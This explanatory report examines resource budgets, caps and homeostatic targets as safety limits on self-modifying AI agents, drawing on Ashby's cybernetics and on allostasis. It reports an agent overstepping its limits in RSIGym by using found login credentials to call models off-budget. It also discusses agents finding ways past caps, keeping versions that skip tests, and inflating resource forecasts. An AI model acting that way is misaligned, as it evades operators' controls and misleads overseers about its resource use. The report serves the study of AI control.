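# Resource budgets and homeostasis as safety limits on self-modifying AI agents

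## What is a resource budget for an AI agent, and why would it make one safer?

A resource budget caps the computing power, money or number of actions an AI agent may use in a set period, such as a day or a week. Budgets limit costs, and some researchers also treat them as a safety measure. The safety argument matters most for agents that can change themselves, because nobody can inspect next month's version in advance.

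An ordinary program carries out steps that someone wrote beforehand, whereas an agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes (Foster, 2026). Foster's working definition of an agent, in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, has four parts: a goal, which may be vague or shift over time; a generator that decides on courses of action; a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next; and an interface through which the agent acts and observes. In current systems, a large language model is the generator, and ordinary software around it supplies the memory and tools. A robot on a fixed path is not an agent in this sense, because someone else chose the path, and neither is a language model that keeps no memory between requests.

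### What a self-modifying agent can change

Researchers usually study self-modification in coding agents, which read, write and run software, because these agents are largely software themselves. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort what such an agent can change into three layers. The shallowest holds its memory, instructions, skills and tools. The middle layer is the code that organises its work, often called the harness or scaffold. The deepest is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Changes to deeper layers affect more of the agent's later decisions and are harder for people to trace or reverse.

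Zhou and colleagues write the agent at round *t* as A(t) = (S, H, θ), for the three layers in that order. An update mechanism uses the record of recent work, including test results and errors, to propose a changed version. If the proposal passes, it becomes A(t+1); otherwise, the old version stays in use. They count changes to the agent as self-modification, such as rewriting the tool it uses to find bugs, but not changes to what it is building, such as fixing a bug in a customer's website.

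Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. Such proofs are out of reach for practical systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from a growing archive, and that agent read the logs of its own failures, chose a feature to add and wrote it into its own code. The score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the underlying model's weights. The search was open-ended, meaning it had no final answer to reach and could always look for another improvement.

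Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights. An agent may keep improving even when its weights are frozen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) says that frozen weights probably set an ultimate limit on what a system can do, but don't show that its abilities have stopped expanding. Weights also no longer always stay frozen. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), language models write the programs that edit their own weights, and the researchers accept an edit only if it passes a fixed outside check on problems that the editing model never sees.

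*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets an agent's budget in money. It is a research environment in which one AI agent tries to improve another AI system, made up of a model and its harness. The agent works on a small machine without graphics processors and has to call paid services to train the model, test it, or buy sample answers from stronger models. The service checks the remaining budget before each call and records the cost afterwards. The agent can look up its balance at any time. When the money runs out, the agent can make no more paid calls, and the platform stops any training run in progress. The experimenters can also restrict the agent to changing only the training data or only the harness, or let it change the data, training settings and harness together. With all three open to change and $500 for each benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised its target system from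 17.67% to 50.33% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. The $500 did not include the cost of the agent's own thinking.

### Three resources and three ways to limit them

A small company might use a coding agent to maintain its software. The job never ends, because after fixing the reported bugs the agent looks for others. It may also rewrite its own instructions, tools and code, or retrain its model, if it expects to work better afterwards. Each week the company allows it 100 GPU-hours, $500 and 1,000 outward actions. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs and trains AI models. The money pays for things from other firms, such as data or calls to a stronger model. An outward action is anything the agent does that has an effect beyond its own workspace, such as sending an email, publishing a change to the live product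 or opening an account. Editing a file in its private copy of the code does not count.

Compute limits how long the agent can think, how many copies of itself it can run and how much retraining it can do. Money limits what it can buy from others, including more compute. If a cloud provider rents out processors at $2 an hour, the $500 budget buys another 250 GPU-hours, so the agent can use 350 rather than the 100 it was allotted. The action count limits how often the agent acts on the outside world, but an email and the deletion of a customer database each count as one action. Foster's list of possible budgets also includes time and risk, where risk means the probability of an irreversible error. Risk is the quantity one would most like to limit, but it can't be measured directly as GPU-hours can.

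There are three ways to hold an agent's use down.

- **A hard cap.** Something outside the agent counts what it uses and refuses any more once the budget is gone. An alert, by contrast, only tells someone that use has passed a threshold.
- **A price.** The agent may use as much as it likes, but every unit counts against its score. Schmidhuber's machine has a price built in, because the formula for what it tries to maximise includes the cost of all its computation, the search for proofs included.
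- **A homeostatic goal.** The agent aims at a target amount of something, and too much is as bad as too little. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which a body holds its temperature steady, sweating when hot and shivering when cold.

Foster uses "budget" only for an amount that the agent itself has to reason about, and "limit" for a ceiling imposed from outside without regard to the agent's goal. The $500 in RSIGym is both, since the platform enforces it and the agent plans around it.

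The three methods can produce the same behaviour on the first day and very different behaviour once the agent has improved itself. Suppose *x* GPU-hours a week yield work worth 40√x dollars, so each extra hour adds a little less than the one before. The agent then rewrites itself and becomes twice as productive, so the same hours yield 80√x dollars.

| Method | What the agent tries to do | GPU-hours at first | GPU-hours after the rewrite |
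|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 100 hours | Get the most value from at most 100 hours | 100 | 100 |
| Price of $2 an hour | Get the most value after subtracting $2 for each hour | 100 | 400 |
| Homeostatic goal of $400 of work | Get as close to $400 of work as possible | 100 | 25 |

Under the price, the agent buys hours until the next one would bring in less than $2. That happens at 100 hours before the rewrite and 400 after it, so a fixed price restrains the agent less as it becomes more capable, unless someone raises it. Under the homeostatic goal, a more capable agent needs fewer hours, only 25 after the rewrite. But the goal doesn't forbid the agent to use more to make sure it hits the target, and because the agent can edit itself, it could also change the target. The cap stays at 100 hours as long as the agent can't tamper with whatever counts them.

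### Why an agent might seek more than it has

Omohundro gave the best-known reason to expect trouble over resources in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His example, in the transcript of his March 2008 conference talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has no goal of harming anyone, but it can't play chess when switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It could also play better with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro argued that the same holds for nearly any goal, because space, time, energy and matter help with nearly all of them, and that an agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. He described these as tendencies that appear unless a designer explicitly counteracts them.

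Bostrom (2012) named the general idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means, because those means make success more likely for many goals in many situations. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that this confuses what would be useful to have with what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become billionaires because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop on the way to gather resources.

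Gallow backs this up with a model of an agent whose desires are unknown. The model represents those desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out. The numbers are drawn at random and independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Suppose the agent faces a one-off choice between two options, such as seizing more computers and leaving them alone. The difference in their expected value to the agent is a weighted sum of these numbers and is as likely to be positive as negative, so the agent is equally likely to prefer either option. Gallow does find biases towards options that leave less to chance and, when choices come in sequence, towards keeping one's desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards resources.

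This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence alone leads to resource-seeking. It has less force against a worry about the company's coding agent, whose goal was not chosen at random. More compute would help the agent fix more bugs, which is its goal, and it may be able to get more with a single request. Gallow grants that training might make some goals more likely than others, but sets the point aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. The objection still applies to how strong the agent's incentive to seek resources is. Even Clark (2026), who writes in the tradition of Omohundro and Bostrom, concedes in *The Veto Variable* that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

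The behaviour of agents in RSIGym fits that concession. Given a total of $2,500 over five runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol spent $161.73 and stopped on its own, while Claude Opus 5.5 spent $2,083.50. GPT-6 Sol left 94% of its budget unspent, so it was not seeking resources in any ordinary sense. A larger budget also did not reliably improve results. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget in four runs, three scores rose, two of them only slightly, and the fourth fell. But in another run, Claude Opus 5 found login credentials that let it call models without drawing on its budget, and it used them until the experimenters stopped the run.

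### The basic case for a budget

An agent with few resources can do little, whatever its goals, so the argument for a budget does not depend on who is right about instrumental convergence. A budget of 100 GPU-hours can keep one GPU running for about 60% of a 168-hour week. If each copy of the coding agent needs its own GPU, running a hundred copies all week would take 16,800 GPU-hours. The agent cannot write separately to a million people with 1,000 actions, and it cannot rent a data centre for $500.

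A hard cap is particularly attractive for a self-modifying agent because it requires only a count of what the agent uses, and the same count still applies after the agent rewrites itself. Most other safeguards require somebody to understand the agent well enough to know its goals or to check that its latest rewrite did not spoil them. A cap also covers ordinary blunders that involve no bad goal or clever plan. Foster describes an agent that monitors a company's cloud servers, notices something odd and starts up more machines to deal with it, running up costs that people see only after it has exceeded its budget.

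Zhang and colleagues relied partly on this reasoning. They put a strict time limit on every run of their self-rewriting agents to guard against exhausted resources and "unbounded behavior", and they reported no sign of harmful conduct. This is weak evidence that the time limit helped, because they also isolated the agents, restricted their network access and monitored the agents' changes to their own code.

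Omohundro doubted that barriers could stop an agent from improving itself. He said that if a change serves an agent's goal, the agent will treat whatever blocks the change as a problem to solve, and he thought it hopeless to close off the workarounds one by one. The same reasoning applies to a cap on compute or money. Whenever more compute would help the coding agent fix more bugs, a way past the 100-hour cap would help it too, and the company built the agent to find ways past obstacles in software. Evaluating a budget therefore means finding out both how much harm it prevents and what behaviour it provokes in the agent.

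## What does cybernetics say a regulator can keep within limits?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, worked out much of its theory of regulation in the 1940s and 1950s. For Ashby, a regulator is anything that keeps disturbances from pushing an important quantity outside its limits. Many regulators measure something and act on the reading. The company's $500 cap on the coding agent's weekly spending is a very simple example. Ashby's results help show which harms a regulator like this can limit.

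### Negative feedback

The thermostat was one of Ashby's standard examples. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a gas-heated kind in which a capsule swells as the temperature rises. The swelling moves a lever that partly closes the gas tap, and the flame shrinks. When the temperature falls, each step reverses. This loop of cause and effect is called feedback, and it is negative feedback because it opposes any departure from the set point.

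If somebody fits the lever backwards, a rise in temperature opens the tap, which raises the temperature further. The feedback is now positive, so the temperature keeps rising. Ashby remarked that one could then put no limit on the temperature without considering factors such as the melting point of the solder.

A company could make the same mistake with a budget. Suppose that whenever an agent uses up its weekly budget, the company assumes it had more useful work to do and raises the next week's allowance by a fifth. If the agent always spends everything it gets, ten raises take the allowance from $500 to about $3,100. The agent stays within the cap every week, but the cap keeps rising because spending all of it triggers the next raise.

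Stability is a property of the whole loop, not of its parts. Ashby pointed out that two systems that are stable alone can become unstable when joined, and that two unstable systems can form a stable whole. A company therefore learns little about the stability of the whole loop by testing its agent and its budget software separately. Ashby also assumed that a system's rules stay fixed during testing. An agent that rewrites itself changes part of the loop, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

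*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) concludes that a regulator driven by errors has to let small errors through to prevent large ones. For example, even a well-built thermostat can't hold a water bath at exactly the right temperature. If someone puts a cold flask in the bath, the thermostat gets no information about it until the flask has begun to chill the water. If the water stayed at exactly the right temperature, the thermostat would receive no signal to act on.

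A regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can do better than one that senses only its effect. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production when the blood cools, but nerves in the skin detect the cold air first, so the cow starts making heat before its blood temperature drops. (Allostasis, in which the target itself moves ahead of need, goes further.) A spending cap that checks every purchase in advance is like the nerves in the skin, and can in principle stop all overspending, whereas someone who reads the bill afterwards can only react to it.

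### Essential variables

Holding spending steady is useful only if spending is the right quantity to control. By Ashby's definition, an animal survives as long as certain quantities, which he called its "essential variables", stay within limits. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him.

The body keeps blood glucose within limits, which Ashby puts at about 0.06% and 0.18%. When it drops below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal also becomes hungrier. When glucose rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18%, the kidneys also remove some. The body thus has several ways to correct the level in each direction, and it starts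 before glucose falls to the lower limit, whereas a hard cap has only one response, which works in one direction and starts at the limit.

Ashby's theory assumes that the variables to protect are already known. He took requirements such as a cat's need to stay dry or a fish's need to stay wet as given. The company has to choose its own variables, which would probably include the contents of the customer database, the secrecy of customers' records and whether the product works.

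Ashby identified an animal's essential variables by looking at what follows a large change in each one. Some changes pass, while others lead to larger and larger deviations until the animal is no longer the same kind of system. By this test, a company's weekly spending would rank below its customer database, because the company will recover from overspending by $50 but may not recover from losing its only copy of the database.

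Nothing ties the coding agent's spending to the state of the database. If the two moved together, spending might still be a good warning sign. An animal's essential variables do move together. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops, its temperature falls to that of the room and bacteria multiply in its tissues, so an observer can infer a great deal from the pulse alone.

### The law of requisite variety

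Ashby also asked how much even the best-built regulator can achieve. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* presents the question as a game. A disturbance determines the row of a table, the regulator selects a column in response to that row, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby's simplest table has three disturbances, three responses and three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
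|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get outcome *a* by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It could also get *b* every time, or *c* every time, but it needs all three responses to do this. With only α, it would get *b*, *a* and *c* for disturbances 1, 2 and 3, so the disturbance alone would determine the outcome.

Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities "variety". His law gives the smallest variety of outcomes that a regulator can achieve when, for any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes.

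A regulator with 3 possible responses to 12 disturbances can be represented by a table with a row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Each cell holds an outcome, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator's task is to choose one cell in each row so that there are as few different outcomes as possible. If it chooses outcome *a* in the first row, it has to change column to get *a* again. Once it has chosen *a* in three rows, it has used all three columns, so the fourth row needs a different outcome. Each outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, and 12 rows need at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. For *r* disturbances and *c* responses, the minimum is *r*/*c*.

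If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator can reach it for at most 3 of the 12 disturbances, because that outcome appears at most three times in the whole table. Four outcomes is also only a lower bound, and some tables may leave more.

Ashby usually wrote the law with logarithms, so that the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In bits, 12 disturbances have a variety of about 3.58 and 3 responses have about 1.58, which leaves at least 2 bits, or 4 outcomes. The regulator can lower this minimum only by having more responses, which Ashby summed up as "variety can destroy variety". For example, a photographer with 20 subjects, each needing a different exposure and focus, needs a camera with at least 20 settings.

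The law is a mathematical fact about tables, so no invention can overturn it, but its condition often fails because some disturbances are harmless or cancel out without any help. If the same outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*). With 12 disturbances, 3 responses and *k* = 4, the minimum is one outcome, so perfect regulation becomes possible, though not certain.

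### A budget regulator that measures only spending

Suppose the company relies on the $500 cap alone. The regulator receives one figure, the week's spending so far, and has two responses, continue and stop. Here are five possible weeks for the agent, with invented figures.

| What the agent does | Spending | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 40 bugs | $60 | Continue | Useful work |
| Fixes 40 bugs and deletes the customer database | $60 | Continue | Serious harm |
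| Fixes 40 bugs and emails customers' records to a stranger | $60 | Continue | Serious harm |
| Rents servers over and over because of a faulty loop | Reaches $500 | Stop | Loss held to $500 |
| Buys computing for an urgent security fix | Reaches $500 | Stop | Security hole stays open |

The first three weeks produce the same reading, so the regulator must respond to them in the same way. Moving the cap does not help, because a $50 cap would interrupt all three, including the good week, and any cap above $60 would let all three through. The last two weeks also have matching readings, although the company would want to stop one and pay for the other.

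A regulator with only two responses can contain a complicated agent if one of them is to stop the agent before it begins. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a statement that the law of requisite variety dictates the range of responses an effective regulator must have. But "stop" breaks the law's condition, because the same entry fills the whole column. The outcome is the same whatever the agent was going to do. A regulator that always stopped the agent would need only one response and no information to reduce the variety of outcomes to one, though the agent would get no work done.

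The budget regulator's main weakness is what it measures. Ashby treated poor information as a separate way for regulation to fail, and gave the examples of a driver with rain on the windscreen and a railway signalman in fog, who has all his levers but doesn't know where the trains are. Ashby also quantified the limit, stating that a regulator can't remove more variety than it can carry as a channel of communication. One continue-or-stop decision a week carries at most one bit, whereas picking out one of 12 equally likely kinds of activity takes about 3.6 bits.

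Extra responses therefore help only if they come with extra information. A third response, "ask a person", could distinguish the good week from the deleted database, because the person can look at the database. Halving the agent's speed whenever it has spent $60 could not, because that response still depends only on the amount spent.

Ashby contrasted two ways of protecting essential variables. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust, which takes a great deal of information. A tortoise's shell blocks blows and bites without telling them apart. The $500 cap works like the shell because it blocks every harm that would cost the agent more than $500 to cause, including harms that nobody thought of. To stop a harm that costs the agent nothing, the company needs something more like the fencer's defence, watching the agent and countering each harmful action.

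### The homeostat and ultrastability

The regulators described so far have fixed settings. Ashby also wanted to explain how an animal learns to regulate something new. A kitten meeting its first fire may walk almost into it. An experienced cat has learned to sit where its skin stays comfortably warm, and to move when the fire flares up or dies down.

Ashby's answer was the homeostat, a machine he completed in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a magnet on top that could swing away from its central position. Each magnet's position affected the other three, creating 20 overlapping feedback loops. Switches set the connections between the units, using values Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain* gives the number of possible wirings as 390,625, the number that four switches with 25 positions each would yield.

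The magnets' positions were the essential variables, and the machine worked like this:

1. Something disturbs the machine, for example a push on one magnet or a reversed connection.
2. If the present settings make the whole machine stable, ordinary negative feedback brings the magnets back to the centre and no setting changes.
3. If the settings make it unstable, a magnet drifts away until it passes a fixed limit.
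4. Passing the limit trips a relay, and a switch moves to its next random value. The machine now has different feedback loops.
5. If the magnets still don't return, the switches keep moving. When the magnets are back in range, the relay cuts off the supply of new values and the settings stay as they are.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable. In a university lecture, Di Paolo (2006) described it as having two feedback loops. The first deals with frequent small disturbances. The second changes the first, but only when an essential variable reaches a critical value.

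The second loop receives only a good or bad signal, with no information about what went wrong. It keeps its current setting while the signal is good and changes it when the signal is bad. Ashby preferred the name "hunt and stick" to "trial and error", because there can be many trials and the important part is the success at the end. He admitted that the method looks fumbling beside an ordinary industrial regulator, but it is easy to build and minor damage has little effect on it. The search can be slow. If each try is independent, it takes two tries on average when half of all settings work, and a thousand when one in a thousand works.

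A self-modifying agent that searches the way Ashby's homeostat does would keep the first configuration that brings its metered resource use within limits, whatever else that configuration does. This is an inference from the homeostat, not a claim Ashby made. The homeostat's designer cared only about the magnets, so any setting that brought them back within limits was a good one. A company running an agent cares about much more than the metered resource, so a configuration that keeps it within limits could still be a bad one.

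Suppose the coding agent changes its own code at random whenever it goes over budget, and 100 of the possible versions stay under $500 a week. 20 of them do the job well, 30 save money by doing almost nothing, and 50 save it by skipping the tests that catch dangerous mistakes. If the search is equally likely to reach any of the 100, it ends with a good version one time in five. The company could add a second meter that counts the bugs fixed. That would rule out the 30 idle versions, but 50 of the remaining 70 would still skip the tests. If the agent reaches one of those 50, both meters read "good" and nothing prompts another change.

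These numbers are made up, and real agents differ from the homeostat in two ways. First, they don't rewrite themselves at random. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, worked from logs of their own failures. An agent that understands its task might go straight to one of the 20 good versions, or it might find a shortcut faster than random changes would. Second, a hard cap does not by itself make an agent change, so the inference applies only where the update process treats a refused purchase as a failure that needs fixing, or where somebody selects versions for staying within budget.

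An agent can also keep a meter's reading within its limit in an unwanted way without rewriting itself. In RSIGym, Claude Opus 5 used credentials it had found, which kept its recorded spending down while its real use went up.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

People arguing about how to control AI often cite Conant and Ashby's paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were true in the ordinary sense of "model", a budget regulator would need a model of the agent it regulates, and a plain spending cap could not be a good regulator of anything.

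The theorem is narrower. Conant and Ashby start with a system that can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds to each state with some action, perhaps choosing at random. State and action together determine the outcome. A regulator is "optimal" if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state with the same action.

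The proof starts with an optimal regulator that, in one particular state, sometimes takes an action leading to outcome 1 and sometimes an action leading to outcome 2. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore mix actions in a given state only when they all lead to the same outcome, which makes all but one of them unnecessary. Removing the extra actions in every state leaves a function from states to actions.

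That function is the "model", and it may contain very little. The regulator that always stops the coding agent before it begins produces the same outcome every time, so the entropy of the outcomes is zero and the regulator is optimal. It is also as simple as a regulator can be, because its function sends every state to "stop", and few people would call that a model of the agent. A regulator that made sure the database was deleted every week would also achieve zero entropy, because entropy measures only how much outcomes vary, not whether they are good. Conant and Ashby knew of other measures, including whether the outcome falls in a set of good ones, but they proved the theorem for entropy.

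In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object that Conant and Ashby's paper does not prove its title even on its own terms. It shows only that optimal regulators without needless complexity are models, not that all optimal regulators are. They credit this point to blog posts by Baez (2016) and Wentworth (2021). Conant and Ashby had conceded it themselves in a comment after the proof, but the title became better known than the comment. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem with its restriction to the simplest regulators, while *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still presents the title's unrestricted claim as the theorem.

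Virgo and colleagues also had doubts because researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Their replacement theorem doesn't use entropy and starts from a set of good states, such as a room between 19°C and 25°C. A device counts as a good regulator if the good states include some group that the device and its surroundings, taken together, never leave once they are in it. An outside observer can then consistently interpret the device's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which the device updates as signals come in. So every good regulator "has a model", but the observer supplies the interpretation, and Virgo and colleagues allow that the model may be trivial.

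A spending cap can hold spending down without modeling the agent, and neither theorem shows otherwise. The original proof doesn't cover a regulator that measures only spending, because it relies on changing the response to one state while leaving the others alone. Such a regulator can't do that when two states give the same reading. The three $60 weeks give a better argument for measuring more about the agent than its spending. To stop only the two harmful weeks, the regulator has to measure something that distinguishes them from the good one.

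## Should a budget stay fixed or change with expected need?

A company that caps its coding agent at 100 units of computing a day has to choose that limit before it knows how much the agent will need each day. The agent may need much less on most days and much more just before a big release. The body faces a similar problem, and physiologists disagree about whether it solves it by holding quantities steady or by changing them ahead of need.

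### Allostasis

In the textbook account, homeostasis corrects a departure from a set point only after it happens. In *Allostasis*, Sterling and Eyer (1988) introduced the title term for a different idea, that the body predicts what it will need and shifts its targets in advance.

The neuroscientist Peter Sterling makes the case in a chapter of Schulkin's *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (2004). His main example is a 24-hour record of one adult's blood pressure.

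| What the person was doing | Blood pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary activity, first two hours | About 110/70 |
| Dozing in a lecture | 80/50 |
| Reacting to a jab with a pin | 150/70 |
| Having sex | 170/90 |
| Sleeping | About 70/40, and 55/30 for one hour |

In the morning the pressure rose almost as high as it had during sex and stayed high for hours. Overall, it spent about as much time far below 110/70 as above it. Sterling argues that if 110/70 were a set point, the pressure would stay close to it except when something exciting pushed it up. He concludes that 110/70 is just the pressure that the person's most common activities require.

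The record shows that blood pressure varies with activity, but it is weaker evidence of prediction, since the spike came after the pinprick. Insulin is a better example. The sight, smell and taste of food trigger its release well before any glucose from the meal reaches the blood, which keeps the later rise in glucose small. Prediction can also raise glucose. The physiologist Walter Cannon reported that Harvard football players about to play a game had so much glucose in their blood that it spilled into their urine.

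Sterling (2012), in *Allostasis: A Model of Predictive Regulation*, argues that prediction is more efficient than correcting errors because it makes errors smaller and rarer and lets organs share resources instead of each keeping a reserve. For example, muscles receive about 1.2 litres of blood a minute at rest and 22 at peak effort. The heart supplies most of the increase by pumping more, but about a tenth of the peak flow is diverted from organs that can temporarily manage with less, such as the kidneys and gut. Blood can't be diverted from the brain, because a person faints within seconds of losing that supply.

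### Does homeostasis already cover this?

Some physiologists think the new word, allostasis, was unnecessary. Ramsay and Woods (2014) describe the dispute in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*. Carpenter called allostasis a vague cluster of ideas that had always been part of homeostasis, and Cabanac said it blurred people's understanding of regulation.

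The history partly supports the critics. When Cannon coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s, he chose "homeo-", meaning similar, over "homo-", meaning the same, because he expected some variation. The rigid set point came later, from engineering. Physiologists were using adjustable set points about 25 years before Sterling and Eyer's chapter. *Rheostasis* (Mrosovsky, 1990) collects many examples of set points that change.

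Fever is an example of a moved target. Ramsay and Woods describe a test for telling a moved target from an ordinary disturbance, based on whether the body opposes the change or promotes it. Someone in a hot room sweats, which opposes the rise in temperature. Someone starting a fever shivers and looks for blankets, which helps the temperature rise. We can't apply this test to Sterling's blood pressure record, because it shows the pressure but not what the body was doing to change it.

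Sterling replies that the idea of moving set points still treats steadiness as the goal, when the real goal is to survive and reproduce as efficiently as possible. Cannon also never discussed learning to anticipate a disturbance. Ramsay and Woods think homeostasis can easily be extended to include such learning, while other researchers use the word only for reactions to a disturbance that has already happened, so the dispute is partly about definitions.

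Allostasis combines acting early with moving the target, but a budget designer can use one without the other. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that earns reward by getting closer to a fixed target temperature. A bell rings before each spell of cold. At first the cold lowers the animal's temperature, but the animal learns to shiver when it hears the bell, and the extra warmth offsets the cold. The animal acts early even though its target never moves. Similarly, a company could keep a fixed weekly budget and have its agent save up for a busy day, or it could raise the budget for that day.

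### Fixed and forecast budgets

Suppose the coding agent needs 60 units of computing on six days of the week and 340 on the seventh, when it tests the whole product before a release. That is 700 units a week, or an average of 100 a day. Under a fixed cap of 100 a day, the agent leaves 40 units unused on each ordinary day and is 240 short on the seventh. The company has authorised 700 units for the week, but the agent can use only 460.

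A regulator that forecast the week correctly would allow 60 units on each of the first six days and 340 on the last, which would let the tests run. It would also be stricter than the fixed cap on ordinary days, because a faulty loop could use no more than 60 units.

The company could also let unused units carry over to later days, or set a weekly budget and leave the timing to the agent. The table compares these rules, assuming the agent uses 60 units on every ordinary day. The last column gives the most that a faulty agent could use in one day.

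| Rule | Available if the peak comes on day 7 | Available if it comes on day 1 | Most in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 a day, with carry-over | 340 | 100 | 700 |
| 700 a week | 340 | 700 | 700 |
| Forecast of a peak on day 7 | 340 | 60 | 340 |

Carry-over works here only because the peak comes last. The weekly budget covers a peak on any day, but an agent that malfunctioned on the first morning could use all 700 units before the cap stopped it. The forecast-based budget limits that loss to 340 units on the forecast peak day and 60 on an ordinary day, but it performs worst of all the options if the peak comes on a different day than forecast.

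The company may care mostly about the weekly total if the budget covers money, but the daily figure matters more for outward actions such as emails, because people need time to notice a problem and step in.

Mrosovsky points out that a regulator can act ahead of a disturbance only if it has, in effect, a model of what the disturbance will do. A self-modifying agent can quickly make that model out of date. If the agent rewrites its tests to run twice as fast, it will need 170 units on the seventh day, and a budget forecast from last month's use will leave another 170 for anything else it decides to do.

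Forecasts save the most when several agents share a budget. Seven agents with the same pattern, each peaking on a different day, together need 700 units a day. Without sharing, the company would have to allow each agent 340 units every day, or 2,380 in all. Sterling says that organs can share blood only because the brain monitors them all, ranks their needs and overrides their local controls. A company's scheduler could do the same for its agents, but if a forecast can override a hard cap, the cap is only as reliable as the forecast.

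### Allostatic load

Constant adjustment also has costs. McEwen and Stellar (1993), in *Stress and the Individual*, introduced the term "allostatic load" for what repeated or long-lasting stress responses cost the body. McEwen (1998), in *Protective and Damaging Effects of Stress Mediators*, describes four ways in which it builds up:

- Stress comes too often.
- The body doesn't get used to a stress that keeps recurring. Most people's levels of the stress hormone cortisol stop rising once they have spoken in public several times, but in about 10% of people they rise every time.
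- The response doesn't switch off. Some people's blood pressure stays high for hours after a stressful arithmetic test.
- One system responds too weakly, and others overreact to make up for it.

Long periods of anxious anticipation add to the load too, so predicting trouble has a cost even if the trouble never comes.

Researchers in a study of ageing measured the load by counting how many of eight readings, such as blood pressure and overnight cortisol, fell in the worst quarter of the group. Among people who were functioning well at the start, those with higher counts were more likely to develop cardiovascular disease and to decline mentally and physically over the next three years. The count therefore helps predict illness, but the study doesn't show that constant adjustment caused it. Ramsay and Woods add that holding a quantity steady also takes effort, so effort doesn't distinguish allostasis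 from homeostasis.

A temporary budget increase can also stay in place too long, although software doesn't wear out as arteries do. Suppose the company raises the daily cap to 340 for the release and nobody lowers it afterwards. A faulty loop could then use 340 units instead of 60 on every ordinary day. The company could prevent this by giving each increase an expiry time.

A regulator that keeps adapting can also adjust to a slow rise. Adaptation is useful in the eye because daylight can be ten billion times as bright as night, while a visual sensor responds well over only a tenfold range. The sensor keeps shifting that range to match the light. But suppose the company sets an alert for whenever the agent uses more than twice its average for the past week. If the agent's use grows by 5% a day, the alert never goes off, though after 60 days the agent is using almost 19 times as much as at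 the start. If the agent started at 60 units a day, a fixed ceiling of 400 would stop it on day 39.

Sterling gives a similar account of the common form of high blood pressure that has no obvious physical cause. The brain keeps predicting high demand, so it makes the kidneys retain salt and water, tightens the blood vessels and increases the appetite for salt. Each part is working normally, but the predicted demand is too high.

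### Inflated forecasts and soft budgets

The agent may know more than anyone else about its upcoming work, so it is an obvious source for the forecast. But even an honest forecast can be wrong, and if a larger forecast brings a larger budget, whoever supplies it has a reason to exaggerate. An agent that needs 340 units and asks for 500 gets 160 to spare. The people who run the agent have the same reason to exaggerate if their employer judges them by how much work the agent does. Cutting every request by a third doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who needs 340 units and expects the cut can ask for 510.

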